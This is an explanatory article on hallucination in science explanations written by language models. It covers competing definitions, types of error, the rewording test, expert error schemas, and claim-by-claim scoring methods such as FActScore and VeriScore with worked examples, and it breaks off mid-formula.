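# Hallucination in science communication by language models: error types, evaluation and verification

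## What counts as a hallucination in a science explanation?

In research on language models, a hallucination is content that a model states as fact although it is false or unsupported by the relevant evidence. A chatbot hallucinates if it gives a student the wrong melting point for gallium, or if it gives the right one but cites a journal article that does not exist. Hallucination matters for science communication because many people now ask language models to explain a concept, summarize a paper or give an overview of a whole literature, and often they cannot tell whether the answer is right.

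A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text. These probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels marking sentences as true or false. Pretraining therefore favours sentences that resemble human writing, and a false sentence about a gene can resemble human writing as closely as a true one.

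Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) showed in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that pretraining pushes models towards false statements even when every sentence in the training text is correct. They treat a model as a classifier that labels a sentence "valid" if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They proved that the model's error rate when generating text is at least roughly twice its error rate when classifying sentences. Models rarely make mistakes in spelling and grammar because these follow patterns, but isolated facts have no pattern to learn. In a simplified setting, the hallucination rate for a type of fact is at least about the share of those facts that occur exactly once in the training text. For example, if 20% of birthdays occur once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training lowers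 such rates, but many scientific facts, such as the effect size in one small trial, are more like birthdays than grammar, and a model will write about them fluently whether or not it gets them right.

### Factuality, faithfulness and where the answer comes from

A factuality error is a statement that contradicts what is known about the world or is not supported by it. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 article in *Nature*, gives the example of a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The correct answer is KRAS G12C, a mutant protein. Under identical instructions, the model sometimes answered G12C and sometimes G12D, a different mutation.

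A faithfulness error is a statement that the source text given to the model does not support. Suppose a user pastes in a report of a trial that found a benefit in adults over 65, and the model summarizes it as finding a benefit in adults in general. The summary is unfaithful even if later trials find that broader benefit.

An explanation can be false without being unfaithful to its source, or the reverse. A faithful summary of a fraudulent paper may be false. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the opposite case with a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a model is asked to report where the document says the Games took place and answers "Paris", its answer is true but unfaithful to the document.

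Nobody can label a hallucination without first deciding what to compare the text with. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) require the labeller to choose a reference (a document, a database, the world at large), specify how much of it the model could see, and set a rule for conflicts, such as "the document overrides general knowledge". An output contains a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false under those choices. These choices change the counts. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an audit of 606 suspected hallucinations in answers about European heart guidelines. Of these, 284 were real, 235 were mistakes by the automatic verifier, and 87 (one in seven) were deviations between sources or mismatches between guideline versions.

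The other distinction is between closed-book and retrieval-augmented generation. In closed-book generation, the model answers from what it learned in training, with no documents or search. The sotorasib question is closed-book, so there is no source text to depart from, and the errors that matter are errors of factuality. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step first fetches documents and adds them to the model's input. For example, if a patient asks at what blood pressure treatment should start and the retrieved guideline passage gives 140, an answer of 130 is unfaithful.

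Retrieval helps with facts that the training text barely covered, but it also brings in bad documents. *Beyond Misinformation* (Shao, 2025) describes how an AI summary in Google's search results repeated an April Fool's story about microscopic bees in computing. The error came from the source, which the summary matched well enough.

Brent Mittelstadt, Chris Russell and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute advise users to give a language model vetted text to rewrite and not to rely on the model for facts, according to the University of Oxford's *Large Language Models pose risk to science with false answers*. Users can then check the output against the text they supplied. This does little for people who turned to the chatbot because they had no such text.

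### The dispute over the word

Researchers have not agreed on what "hallucination" covers. According to Liu and colleagues, the word first referred to machine translations that were unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to any passage that the source did not support, even a true one. Once chatbots began to answer questions without a source, people also began using it for fluent text that is factually wrong.

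Bang and colleagues object to that last step. They define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data, and they treat factual error as a separate problem. For example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 may answer that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. They do not count this as a hallucination because the answer, though out of date, matches the training data. They separate the two problems because the remedies differ. A model that declines to answer when uncertain will hallucinate less without knowing anything more, whereas fresh documents add knowledge. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the same division. The division seems sensible for developers but is much less useful for judging science explanations, because a superseded drug dose misleads a patient just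 as badly when the training data contained it, and outsiders can rarely inspect those data.

Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be stated confidently to count as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that the word should apply only to errors that a model states without any sign of doubt. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 reported doing so in their own work.

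The separation makes a visible difference to results. OpenAI's page compares two of its older models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

By accuracy alone the two are nearly level, with o4-mini slightly ahead. Yet it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

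The dispute over whether hallucination is inevitable depends on the same choice of definition. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input. OpenAI maintains that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because the proof counts any mismatch between the model's output and a ground-truth function as a hallucination, and on a strict reading "I don't know" is a mismatch too.

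Some people would drop the word "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue for a more precise metaphor. "Confabulation", a clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory without intent to deceive, has become more common. *Confabulation* (2024) lists the arguments for the term: it does not imply that a model perceives anything, it is more considerate of people with mental illness, and it suggests no malice. The paper also concedes that both words liken software to a psychiatric patient. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred a third term, "fabrication".

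"Confabulation" has two technical senses that nearly contradict each other. In the *Nature* article on semantic entropy, it means an answer that is wrong and arbitrary, one that changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Kim and colleagues use it for an error that persists however one rephrases the question or adjusts the settings. The inconsistent answer about sotorasib is a clear confabulation in the *Nature* sense, but Kim and colleagues would call it a "semantic illusion", their term for an error that some equivalent prompt corrects.

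As defined at the outset, a "hallucination" is content that a model states as fact although it is false or unsupported by the relevant evidence. This definition covers both factuality and faithfulness errors. It excludes "I don't know" and openly tentative answers, as Kim and colleagues recommend. It is broader than the definition of Liu and colleagues in one respect, because they label claims that nobody can evaluate "unknown" rather than hallucinations. Including unsupported claims means that the definition will sometimes cover a true statement for which no one has found a source. That seems acceptable for science explanations, since a reader who can find no support for a claim has no good reason to rely on it.

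### Who reads these explanations, and what raises the stakes

Science communication by language models takes several forms, which expose readers to different errors. The simplest is the concept explanation, such as a paragraph on CRISPR for a student, which is often written closed-book. Paper summaries serve journalists, patients and busy researchers, and their main risk is unfaithfulness to the paper. Answers with citations can also cite a work that does not exist or does not contain the claim. Literature reports, in which a system searches for and synthesises dozens of papers, go to researchers and officials, who may read them instead of the papers.

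Chatbot use is better documented in general and for health than for science as a whole. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that roughly one in four US adults use chatbots daily. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) puts the share who have ever used one at 49%, up from 33% in 2024. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 34% said they use chatbots for at least one health purpose and a quarter said they use them to diagnose symptoms. Among these users, 47% find the information extremely or very helpful and only 5% find it unhelpful. These ratings measure helpfulness rather than accuracy, which is hard to judge for someone who asked because they did not know the answer.

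Readers' inability to check an answer is one thing that makes a use high-stakes. A cardiologist may notice a wrong threshold, but a patient has only the wording to go on, and a confidently worded error gives no sign that it needs checking. The errors can also be as small as one changed digit, which leaves the answer looking just like a correct one. In the heart-guideline audit, experts confirmed 59 distinct hallucinations, of which 42% altered a numeric threshold, 24% altered the strength or logic of a recommendation, and about 10% were fabricated attributions.

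How readers might act on an error also matters, and health researchers sometimes include this in the definition. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* cites a definition of medical hallucinations as incorrect or misleading information that "could adversely affect clinical decision making and patient outcomes". Readers may also pass the error on. When an official copies it into a briefing, or a researcher copies it into a review article or a clinical guideline, it reaches people who never saw the chatbot's answer and who have reason to trust the document. Shao doubts that gatekeepers will catch much of this, because there is too much generated text for people to review and slightly wrong figures are hard to spot.

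Kalai and colleagues offer a way to quantify the stakes of an error. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model that is right with probability p can expect p − L(1 − p) points from answering, which is positive only if p exceeds L/(1 + L). At L = 1, answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. At L = 9, which might suit a question about drug interactions, the threshold is 90%. They tested four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of hard, obscure questions. Even with the penalty stated before they answered, all four scored below zero at both L = 3 and L = 9, so each would have scored higher by never answering. Newer models may do better.

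### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

Standard measures in studies of hallucination include precision, recall and F1. Suppose an explanation contains 100 claims, 10 of them false, and an automatic checker flags 8 claims, of which 6 are false. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, here 6/8 or 0.75. Recall is the share of false claims that the checker flags, here 6/10 or 0.60. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.67. F1 would be low if the checker flagged every claim, or only the one it rated most likely to be false.

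When the same measures are used to score the model's own text, precision becomes the share of its statements or citations that are correct. Recall needs a target, because there is no complete list of what a model should have written. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) sets the target for citations at 5, the median number that the models in its test produced. A model that gives two citations, both real, then has a precision of 1, a recall of 2/5 and an F1 of 0.57. One that gives ten citations, five of them invented, has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Ranking models by F1 alone can therefore place a model that invents half its citations above one that invents none.

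All these figures presuppose that someone knows which claims are false. Usually two people judge the same claims, and the researchers report how often they agree. Raw agreement flatters them when one label is much more common than the other. Take 200 claims, and two judges who each mark 90% of them "supported":

| | Judge B: supported | Judge B: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: supported | 165 | 15 | 180 |
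| Judge A: unsupported | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

They agree on 170 claims, or 85%. But two judges who handed out labels at random in these proportions would both choose "supported" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both choose "unsupported" 1% of the time, for 82% agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how far the judges got beyond luck, as a share of how far they could have got:

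kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each judge had marked half the claims "supported", chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. Some researchers therefore think kappa is too low when one label dominates, and many papers report both kappa and percentage agreement. The low kappa still deserves attention because the table shows that judge B agreed on only 5 of the 20 claims that judge A called unsupported, and unsupported claims are what a hallucination study is meant to find.

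Annotators run into this problem in practice. When Abu Ahmad and colleagues had two people judge claims from the arts and humanities, they agreed on 73% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.06. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 71%.

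## What kinds of error does a yes-or-no label hide?

Many evaluations label each text or claim as hallucinated or not. These labels are enough to compute an error rate, but a model that gets dates wrong can have the same rate as one that invents its sources, and the two kinds of error need different checks. Researchers have therefore proposed several ways of sorting hallucinations into types.

### Six types of error

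Abu Ahmad and colleagues, who tested how 18 models explain scientific concepts, list six types of error. They took five that each appeared in at least two earlier classifications, and added attribution errors because language models often invent citations. The definitions and examples in the table follow theirs, with corrections in brackets. The last column gives a check that could catch each type.

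| Type | What is wrong | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity error | The claim names the wrong person or thing | Newton first published the theory of relativity (Einstein did) | Look up the name in a reference work |
| Relation error | The claim connects the right things in the wrong way | Alexander Fleming synthesized penicillin (he discovered it) | Find a source that mentions both and compare the verb |
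| Numeric error | A number is wrong | Water boils at 90°C at standard atmospheric pressure (100°C) | Compare the number and unit with a reference value |
| Unverifiability | No trusted source supports the claim | Mindfulness meditation activates the parasympathetic nervous system in 73% of clinical cases | Search the literature for support |
| Overclaim | The claim exaggerates the scope, exclusivity or certainty of a finding | Cognitive behavioural therapy eliminates all symptoms of depression | Compare the strength of the wording with the strength of the evidence |
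| Attribution error | The cited work does not exist, or does not say what the text cites it for | An invented DOI (the permanent identifier of a publication) | Look up the work in a bibliographic database, then read it |

Abu Ahmad and colleagues call entity, relation and numeric errors "semantic frame errors". In linguistics, a semantic frame describes an event or relation and its participants. In a frame error, one part of that description is wrong, and a checker with the right source can usually point to it. Unverifiability, overclaim and attribution errors are "content verifiability errors", which concern how a claim relates to its evidence. Checking these takes more judgement. Someone who finds no support for a claim must decide when to stop looking, and someone who suspects an overclaim has to weigh a body of evidence.

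Abu Ahmad and colleagues directly measured only the three verifiability types. For overclaim, they estimated how certain the wording sounds and how high a probability the model assigned to its own words. Neither estimate compares a claim with the evidence for it. Their definition of overclaim is also a little inconsistent. They describe overclaims as usually too inflated to be check-worthy, but their example about depression is easy to check because one patient with a remaining symptom would refute it.

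The scheme derives from *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021), which sorts errors in news summaries into seven types and three families. Abu Ahmad and colleagues kept the frame and verifiability families but dropped the third, discourse errors, which arise between statements. For example, according to one article in the 2021 paper, scientists had to sequence the DNA of the Ebola virus before they could run vaccine trials. A summary that puts the trials first makes a discourse error. The omission matters because science explanations are full of causes and sequences, and an explanation can be wrong about how two true statements are connected.

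### One paragraph, five errors

The following paragraph, constructed for illustration, is about perovskite solar cells, which absorb light with a thin layer of crystalline material:

> In 2009, Tsutomu Miyasaka's group reported a perovskite solar cell with an efficiency of 13.8%. Moisture stabilizes the light-absorbing layer. Faulty seals cause 41% of failures in rooftop installations. Perovskite cells will replace silicon in every application, as Lindqvist and Marsh showed in *Silicon's Last Decade* (2021).

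The efficiency figure is a numeric error, because the cell reached 3.8%. The sentence about moisture is a relation error, because moisture degrades the layer. The 41% figure is unverifiable, because it was made up for this example. The last sentence contains an overclaim ("every application") and an attribution error, because Lindqvist, Marsh and their paper are fictitious.

Suppose a second paragraph on the same subject is correct except that it dates the cell to 2008. Under the definition by Liu and colleagues, one false claim is enough to make a text a hallucination, so both paragraphs get the same label. Counting the errors would separate them, five to one, but it would give the wrong year the same weight as the error about moisture, which would leave a student unable to understand why manufacturers seal the cells.

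The types also need different corrections. An editor can correct the efficiency and reverse the verb in the second sentence, but must delete the 41% unless someone finds a source for it. Deleting the reference to the fictitious paper does not correct the overclaim.

Automatic checks also catch some kinds of error better than others. Pagnoni and colleagues compared nine automatic metrics with human labels on 2,250 summaries. ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference text, was best at detecting information that was absent from the article. Its scores correlated negatively with human judgements of frame errors, probably because swapping one name hardly changes the overlap. FactCC, a classifier trained on artificial mistakes, did best on frame errors and was almost useless for discourse errors. All nine metrics correlated weakly with human judgement overall, and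 better tools now exist. Still, an average score alone would not have shown which errors each metric missed.

Typed labels also showed that, on one of the two news datasets, pretrained models made far fewer errors than older models, mostly because they made fewer frame errors. Discourse errors made up a larger share of the errors that remained. Binary labels would have shown the improvement but not the change in what a checker should look for.

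### Errors that rewording corrects

Kim and colleagues sort errors by whether the model can produce the right answer at all. Their test needs a question with a known answer and works as follows:

1. Ask the model the question. If the answer is correct, stop.
2. Ask again in many equivalent forms, varying the phrasing, the instructions and the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. None of these versions may add a hint.
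3. Label the error: a semantic illusion if any version produces the correct answer, a confabulation if every answer is wrong and none expresses doubt, and "expressed uncertainty" if every answer is wrong or missing but at least one expresses doubt.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", even though they know that the ark was Noah's.

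Kim and colleagues ran the test with 30 paraphrases per question on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. About ten paraphrases were enough to produce labels that agreed with those from the full set at a kappa of roughly 0.8. Adding paraphrases can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured rate of confabulation is an upper limit on how often a model cannot give the right answer under any phrasing.

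A reader who rewords a question once will usually get another wrong answer, even if the error is "correctable by rewording". For a typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%. At 13%, ten independent attempts would all fail about a quarter of the time. A reader who does get a different answer can't tell which one is right, so the test is a diagnostic for developers, who have the answer key.

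Kim and colleagues distinguish between a model that lacks a fact and one that misapplies it because the remedies differ. Changing the prompt may be enough if the model can already produce the fact, but otherwise someone has to supply it. Of the 91 papers from 2021 to 2025 that they audited, 15% concluded that models need outside knowledge, and most of those had never tested whether rewording the prompt would fix the error. Yet 19 of the 24 first authors they surveyed (79%) selected this distinction as an important way to categorize hallucinations, while between 41% and 50% selected the type of error or its sensitivity to wording.

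Kim and colleagues then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The table gives average results for the methods that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty. "With invitation" means the test in step 2 told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, without invitation | 34% | 36% | 23% |
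| Missed, with invitation | 50% | 36% | 31% |
| Detected errors corrected, without invitation | 4% | 30% | 0% |
| Detected errors corrected, with invitation | 2% | 30% | 0.4% |

Methods based on uncertainty signals are best at flagging answers that already admit doubt, which readers need least help with. They correct almost no confabulations. Methods that bring in external knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, the only group to correct more than a few, though they too did better on semantic illusions. Among the uncertainty signals, comparing repeated answers worked best for correcting semantic illusions, and the model's internal activations worked best for confabulations. These figures are averages, and individual methods varied widely. All the questions were short factual ones from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and SimpleQA. The results may not carry over to science explanations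 or to larger models.

The invitation reduced the share of errors labelled confabulations from 36% to 4% and raised expressed uncertainty from 2% to 32%, but the original question and the answer a user would have received to it stayed the same. The labels are a problem because, under the rule in step 3, a confident falsehood no longer counts as a hallucination if the model would have expressed doubt when prompted differently. This may help a developer choose a prompt, but it doesn't help a user who has read the falsehood.

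For science communication, it seems better to judge doubt from the answer the reader sees. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition on detecting hallucinations, did this. Its two annotators classed a wrong answer that expressed uncertainty as an error but not a hallucination. They agreed almost perfectly, with kappas between 0.94 and 0.98 across 17 models. But they had verified answers to compare against, which makes the task much easier than judging a typical science explanation.

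The rewording test mostly applies to half of the six types, so it does not replace them. A developer could ask a model for the efficiency of the 2009 solar cell in ten ways and see whether 3.8% ever appears. The test would not work for the 41% of failures, because there is no correct answer to recover. Kim and colleagues therefore studied mainly the kinds of error that Abu Ahmad and colleagues did not measure.

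### What researchers notice in answers about their own papers

A third approach starts from what experts object to. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, built a retrieval-augmented system around Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, and had scientists question it about papers they had written themselves. Two experts first wrote comments on 68 answers. The team grouped these comments into 20 error patterns and seven categories:

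- **Incorrect answers**, including misreadings of the paper and self-contradictions.
- **Hallucinations**, which here means invented material only. For example, the system expanded "BVI noise" (blade-vortex interaction) as "Boundary Value Problem" and went on to explain the wrong thing.
- **Incomplete answers**, such as a list of a method's limitations that leaves out the main one.
- **Misread questions**, including answers to a different question.
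- **Synthesis problems**, such as crediting one paper with another paper's method.
- **Formatting problems**, including wordiness and wrong notation.
- **System failures**, such as reporting that the paper lacks information when it is there.

Ten more scientists then tried the schema. Each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers, commented freely on the answers, and reviewed the answers again using a 34-question checklist based on the schema. The table shows how many of the ten noticed certain errors at each stage.

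| Error | Without the checklist | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Ignored a whole paper | 1 | 2 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citations or citation details | 1 | 8 |

The checklist added little for errors of substance, which the experts had mostly caught already, but a lot for citation errors. Only one expert had set out to check citations unprompted, and another noticed a problem because the system had got the expert's own name wrong. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper's table gives eight experts, while its text names five. Martin-Boyle and colleagues counted experts, not errors, so their figures don't show how many additional errors the checklist uncovered. The experts always used the checklist second, and no comparison group simply took another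 look, so some of the gain may come from having more time.

Even so, these were scientists reading about their own work, and nearly all of them overlooked a type of error they could have caught by looking up a reference. Asking "does this citation exist?" makes judges check the reference, which they can easily forget to do when asked only "is this a hallucination?" However, the experts found answering 34 questions tiring.

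### Objections to typed labels

The most obvious objection to these types is that they overlap. The last sentence about perovskite cells, for example, contains two errors of different types. A fairly easy solution is to label stretches of text instead of whole answers, as in *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic questions and answers.

Claims are harder to classify when their type depends on what the checker finds. The claim that meditation works in 73% of cases is unverifiable until someone finds a study that puts the figure at 40%, and then it is a numeric error. Researchers also define error types differently. *HalluPeer* (2026), a scheme for machine-written peer reviews, has nine broad categories and splits what Abu Ahmad and colleagues call overclaim into "overgeneralization" and "hyperbole". *Mycelium* (2026) compared many such schemes and found that their categories match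 many-to-many, so a category in one may correspond to parts of several in another. Rates of "fabrication" from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies define the term the same way.

Judges also agree less about the type of an error than about whether there is one. In the study of news summaries, three annotators agreed on whether a sentence was factual with a kappa of 0.58 (using a version of the measure for more than two judges). For the type of error, kappa was 0.39, even though this figure covered only sentences that all three had already judged false. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of AI agents in industry, compared a language model's labels with human ones. Kappa was at least 0.595 for errors that a judge could spot from local evidence, but at most 0.211 for logical and referential errors, which require comparing several steps. Judges probably can't label errors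 as precisely as a scheme with dozens of fine types requires.

Noisy type labels can still be worth collecting. Pagnoni and colleagues report that having annotators name the type of error made the yes-or-no judgement more reliable. The majority verdict of their three crowd workers agreed with an expert's at a kappa of 0.86, compared with 0.65 in an earlier study. But they also trained, tested and monitored their workers, so the typology may explain only part of the improvement. Type labels can also reveal differences between subject areas. In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, factual fabrication made up 11% of all errors but 29% of those in geography.

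Abu Ahmad and colleagues found that their measures of unverifiability, overclaim and attribution barely correlate, and they conclude that these are independent dimensions of error. This argument for typed labels is weaker than it looks, because even their two measures of unverifiability correlated with each other at only 0.22. The low correlations between types may therefore reflect noisy measurement more than real independence.

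A claim may also be judged unverifiable only because the checker had too little to read. Pagnoni and colleagues compared each summary with one article, so it was clear what counted as unsupported. A science explanation can draw on the whole literature, and no tool searches all of that. One of the two tools that Abu Ahmad and colleagues used searched a single survey article per concept. If that survey covered only the durability of perovskite cells, the tool would label a true sentence about their efficiency in 2009 as unsupported.

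It would help if evaluators separated claims that a source contradicts from claims for which they found no support, and named the sources they searched. They could also set aside sentences that no evidence could settle. ANAH, one of the datasets that *Mycelium* compares, has separate labels for contradicted statements, unverifiable ones and sentences without any checkable fact. It is not always clear whether a claim can be checked, though. Two annotators working for Abu Ahmad and colleagues disagreed about whether evidence could settle the claim that silver nanoparticles provide "superior" antibacterial coatings for medical implants, which does not specify what they are superior to.

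None of the six types covers omission. An explanation could report that perovskite cells have gone from 3.8% efficiency to more than 26% in the laboratory without mentioning that they degrade much faster than silicon panels. Every claim would pass, but the explanation would mislead the reader. Martin-Boyle and colleagues often found such gaps. Incompleteness accounted for 44% of the errors in answers to questions about procedures. In one answer, the system correctly listed four measurements of a microphone's performance but left out the conditions under which engineers had made them, so the experts considered the description inaccurate. Another expert asked how manufacturers make diffractive optics and received an account of their properties. The expert commented that "none of it's wrong. But it's not the question that was asked".

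Misleading emphasis is even harder to classify. The experts initially used "misleading" as a separate label, but the team dropped it because many kinds of error can mislead, so it describes an effect of errors rather than a type. That is reasonable for answers that contain some other error, but it leaves no label for an explanation that is accurate and reasonably complete but gives three sentences to a promising result and half a sentence to its failure to replicate. Adding a seventh type would not solve this, because the types describe individual claims and the problem is in how they were selected. To catch it, a judge needs some idea of what a good answer would have included, which the scientists in this study had because they had written the papers.

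## How is a long explanation scored claim by claim, and do experts agree with the score?

A 200-word explanation of a scientific concept makes about twenty claims, and a few can be wrong while the rest are right. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that even single sentences in ChatGPT's biographies contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

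They therefore split each text into atomic claims, short statements that each give one piece of information, and checked every claim against evidence. Researchers call this method decompose-and-verify, and most automatic scores for long answers now use it. The first sentence of the solar-cell paragraph in the previous section shows how it works: "In 2009, Tsutomu Miyasaka's group reported a perovskite solar cell with an efficiency of 13.8%."

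1. Extraction: a language model splits the sentence into two claims, that Miyasaka's group reported a perovskite solar cell in 2009 and that this cell had an efficiency of 13.8%.
2. Retrieval: a search program fetches passages about each claim, including one that gives the efficiency as 3.8%.
3. Judgement: a second model compares each claim with the passages. It marks the first claim "supported" and the second "unsupported".
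4. Aggregation: the program combines the verdicts into a score, here one supported claim out of two, or 0.5.

### Splitting the text

Min and colleagues designed FActScore for biographies, and its extractor turns everything in the text into claims. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) shows that this causes problems with other kinds of writing. For example, FActScore extracted the claim "His notable film credits include The Game", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is. SAFE, a successor by Wei and colleagues (2024), adds a step that replaces such pronouns with names and another that drops irrelevant claims, but Song and colleagues found that the second step also removed checkable claims. SAFE also split one passage about a museum into four overlapping claims, the first of which was "Longwood House is a place". Such overlaps distort the score because the same fact counts several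 times, and trivial claims raise it because they are almost always true.

VeriScore, the alternative that Song and colleagues built, extracts only verifiable claims and skips advice, fiction and opinion. They define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, along with any details of time, place or relation needed to identify it. The extractor also reads up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after it, so that it can replace pronouns with what they refer to. Three raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of 360 comparisons. The comparison somewhat favoured VeriScore, because the raters had to pick the list with the least unverifiable content, and Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's relevance step to save time and money.

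Current models make few outright mistakes when they split text into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, 13 made no sense without their context, and the model had missed 3 others. They did not check whether the claims were worth verifying, which is the harder problem in science.

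Some statements also lose their meaning when a model splits them into smaller claims. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the precedent that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set for later presidents, which can't be split without losing its point. Scientific findings often have the same problem. If an explanation says that a drug slowed tumour growth in mice, but only at the highest dose, an extractor that produces "the drug slowed tumour growth" has created an overclaim that wasn't in the explanation.

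### Finding evidence and reaching a verdict

FActScore searches Wikipedia, gives the judge model the five most relevant passages and asks whether the claim is true or false. VeriScore searches Google for the claim and gives its judge the titles and snippets of up to ten results, but not the pages themselves. This is still slow. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that a typical 14-sentence answer requires about 60 calls to models or search engines, which take roughly 100 seconds.

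VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" if the search results either contradict it or are inconclusive. Song and colleagues merged these two categories because contradictions were rare. They had three annotators compare 320 claims with their search results, and the annotators found support for 176 claims (55%), a contradiction for 9 (2.8%), and inconclusive evidence for the other 135. Some of the inconclusive claims were too general, such as a claim that a journal had published a systematic review on nicotine in 2019, without saying which review. For others, no search result confirmed the connection between the parts of the claim.

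Min and colleagues found a similar mixture among 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported in biographies written by PerplexityAI, a chatbot with web search. In 13 cases, a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. In 7 more, the relevant page lacked something it should have included if the claim were true. The other 10 were 5 subjective statements, 3 annotator mistakes, 1 irrelevant claim and 1 case in which Wikipedia was inconsistent.

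### Two formulas

FActScore is the share of claims that the evidence supports. If an answer contains n claims and S of them are supported, its score is S/n, and a model's score is the average over all the questions it did not decline. This measures precision only, so a model could do well by writing one safe sentence. The software that Min and colleagues released therefore includes a penalty for short answers. According to PyPI's *FActScore* page, which documents the package, the penalty applies by default to answers with fewer than 10 claims, or roughly two sentences. The code, which uithub mirrors, computes it as follows:

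score = S/n if n is greater than γ, and (S/n) × exp(1 − γ/n) otherwise, with γ = 10

VeriScore combines precision with a form of recall:

- precision P = S/n
- recall R = S/K, or 1 if S is greater than K
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if no claim is supported

K is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. For each field, Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims the extractor found per answer across all models. In the test of scientific explanations described below, K was 19.

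Suppose 15 of an explanation's 20 claims are supported. Precision is 15/20 = 0.75, recall is 15/19 = 0.79, and F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.79 / (0.75 + 0.79) = 0.77. When S is no larger than K, the F1 formula simplifies to 2S/(n + K), which is 30/39 here. The table compares this explanation with three other hypothetical ones.

| Claims | Supported | FActScore | VeriScore with K = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
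| 12 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

VeriScore gives the same score to an explanation with 12 claims, all supported, and one with 20 claims, 5 of them unsupported. A long text in which half the claims lack support can score higher than a short one in which every claim is supported. This may be reasonable for someone who wants a full overview, but the 12-claim explanation is clearly better for a patient who cannot tell supported claims from unsupported ones.

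The score also depends on how K is chosen. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the underlying model, sets K to the median number of supported claims instead of the median number of all claims. If that lowered K from 19 to 14, the first explanation in the table would score 0.86 with no change to its text. VeriScores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and adding a few long-winded models to a test can raise K and lower the other models' scores.

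Recall in this sense also has nothing to do with whether the explanation covers the right facts. Any 19 supported claims are enough. *Beyond Precision* (2026) keeps VeriScore's extraction step but compares the claims with a list of facts relevant to the question. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) goes further and scores an answer against a list of checks on what a good answer should contain. A judge model marks each check as met, partially met, missing or contradicted, and the score for a group of checks is

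(M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

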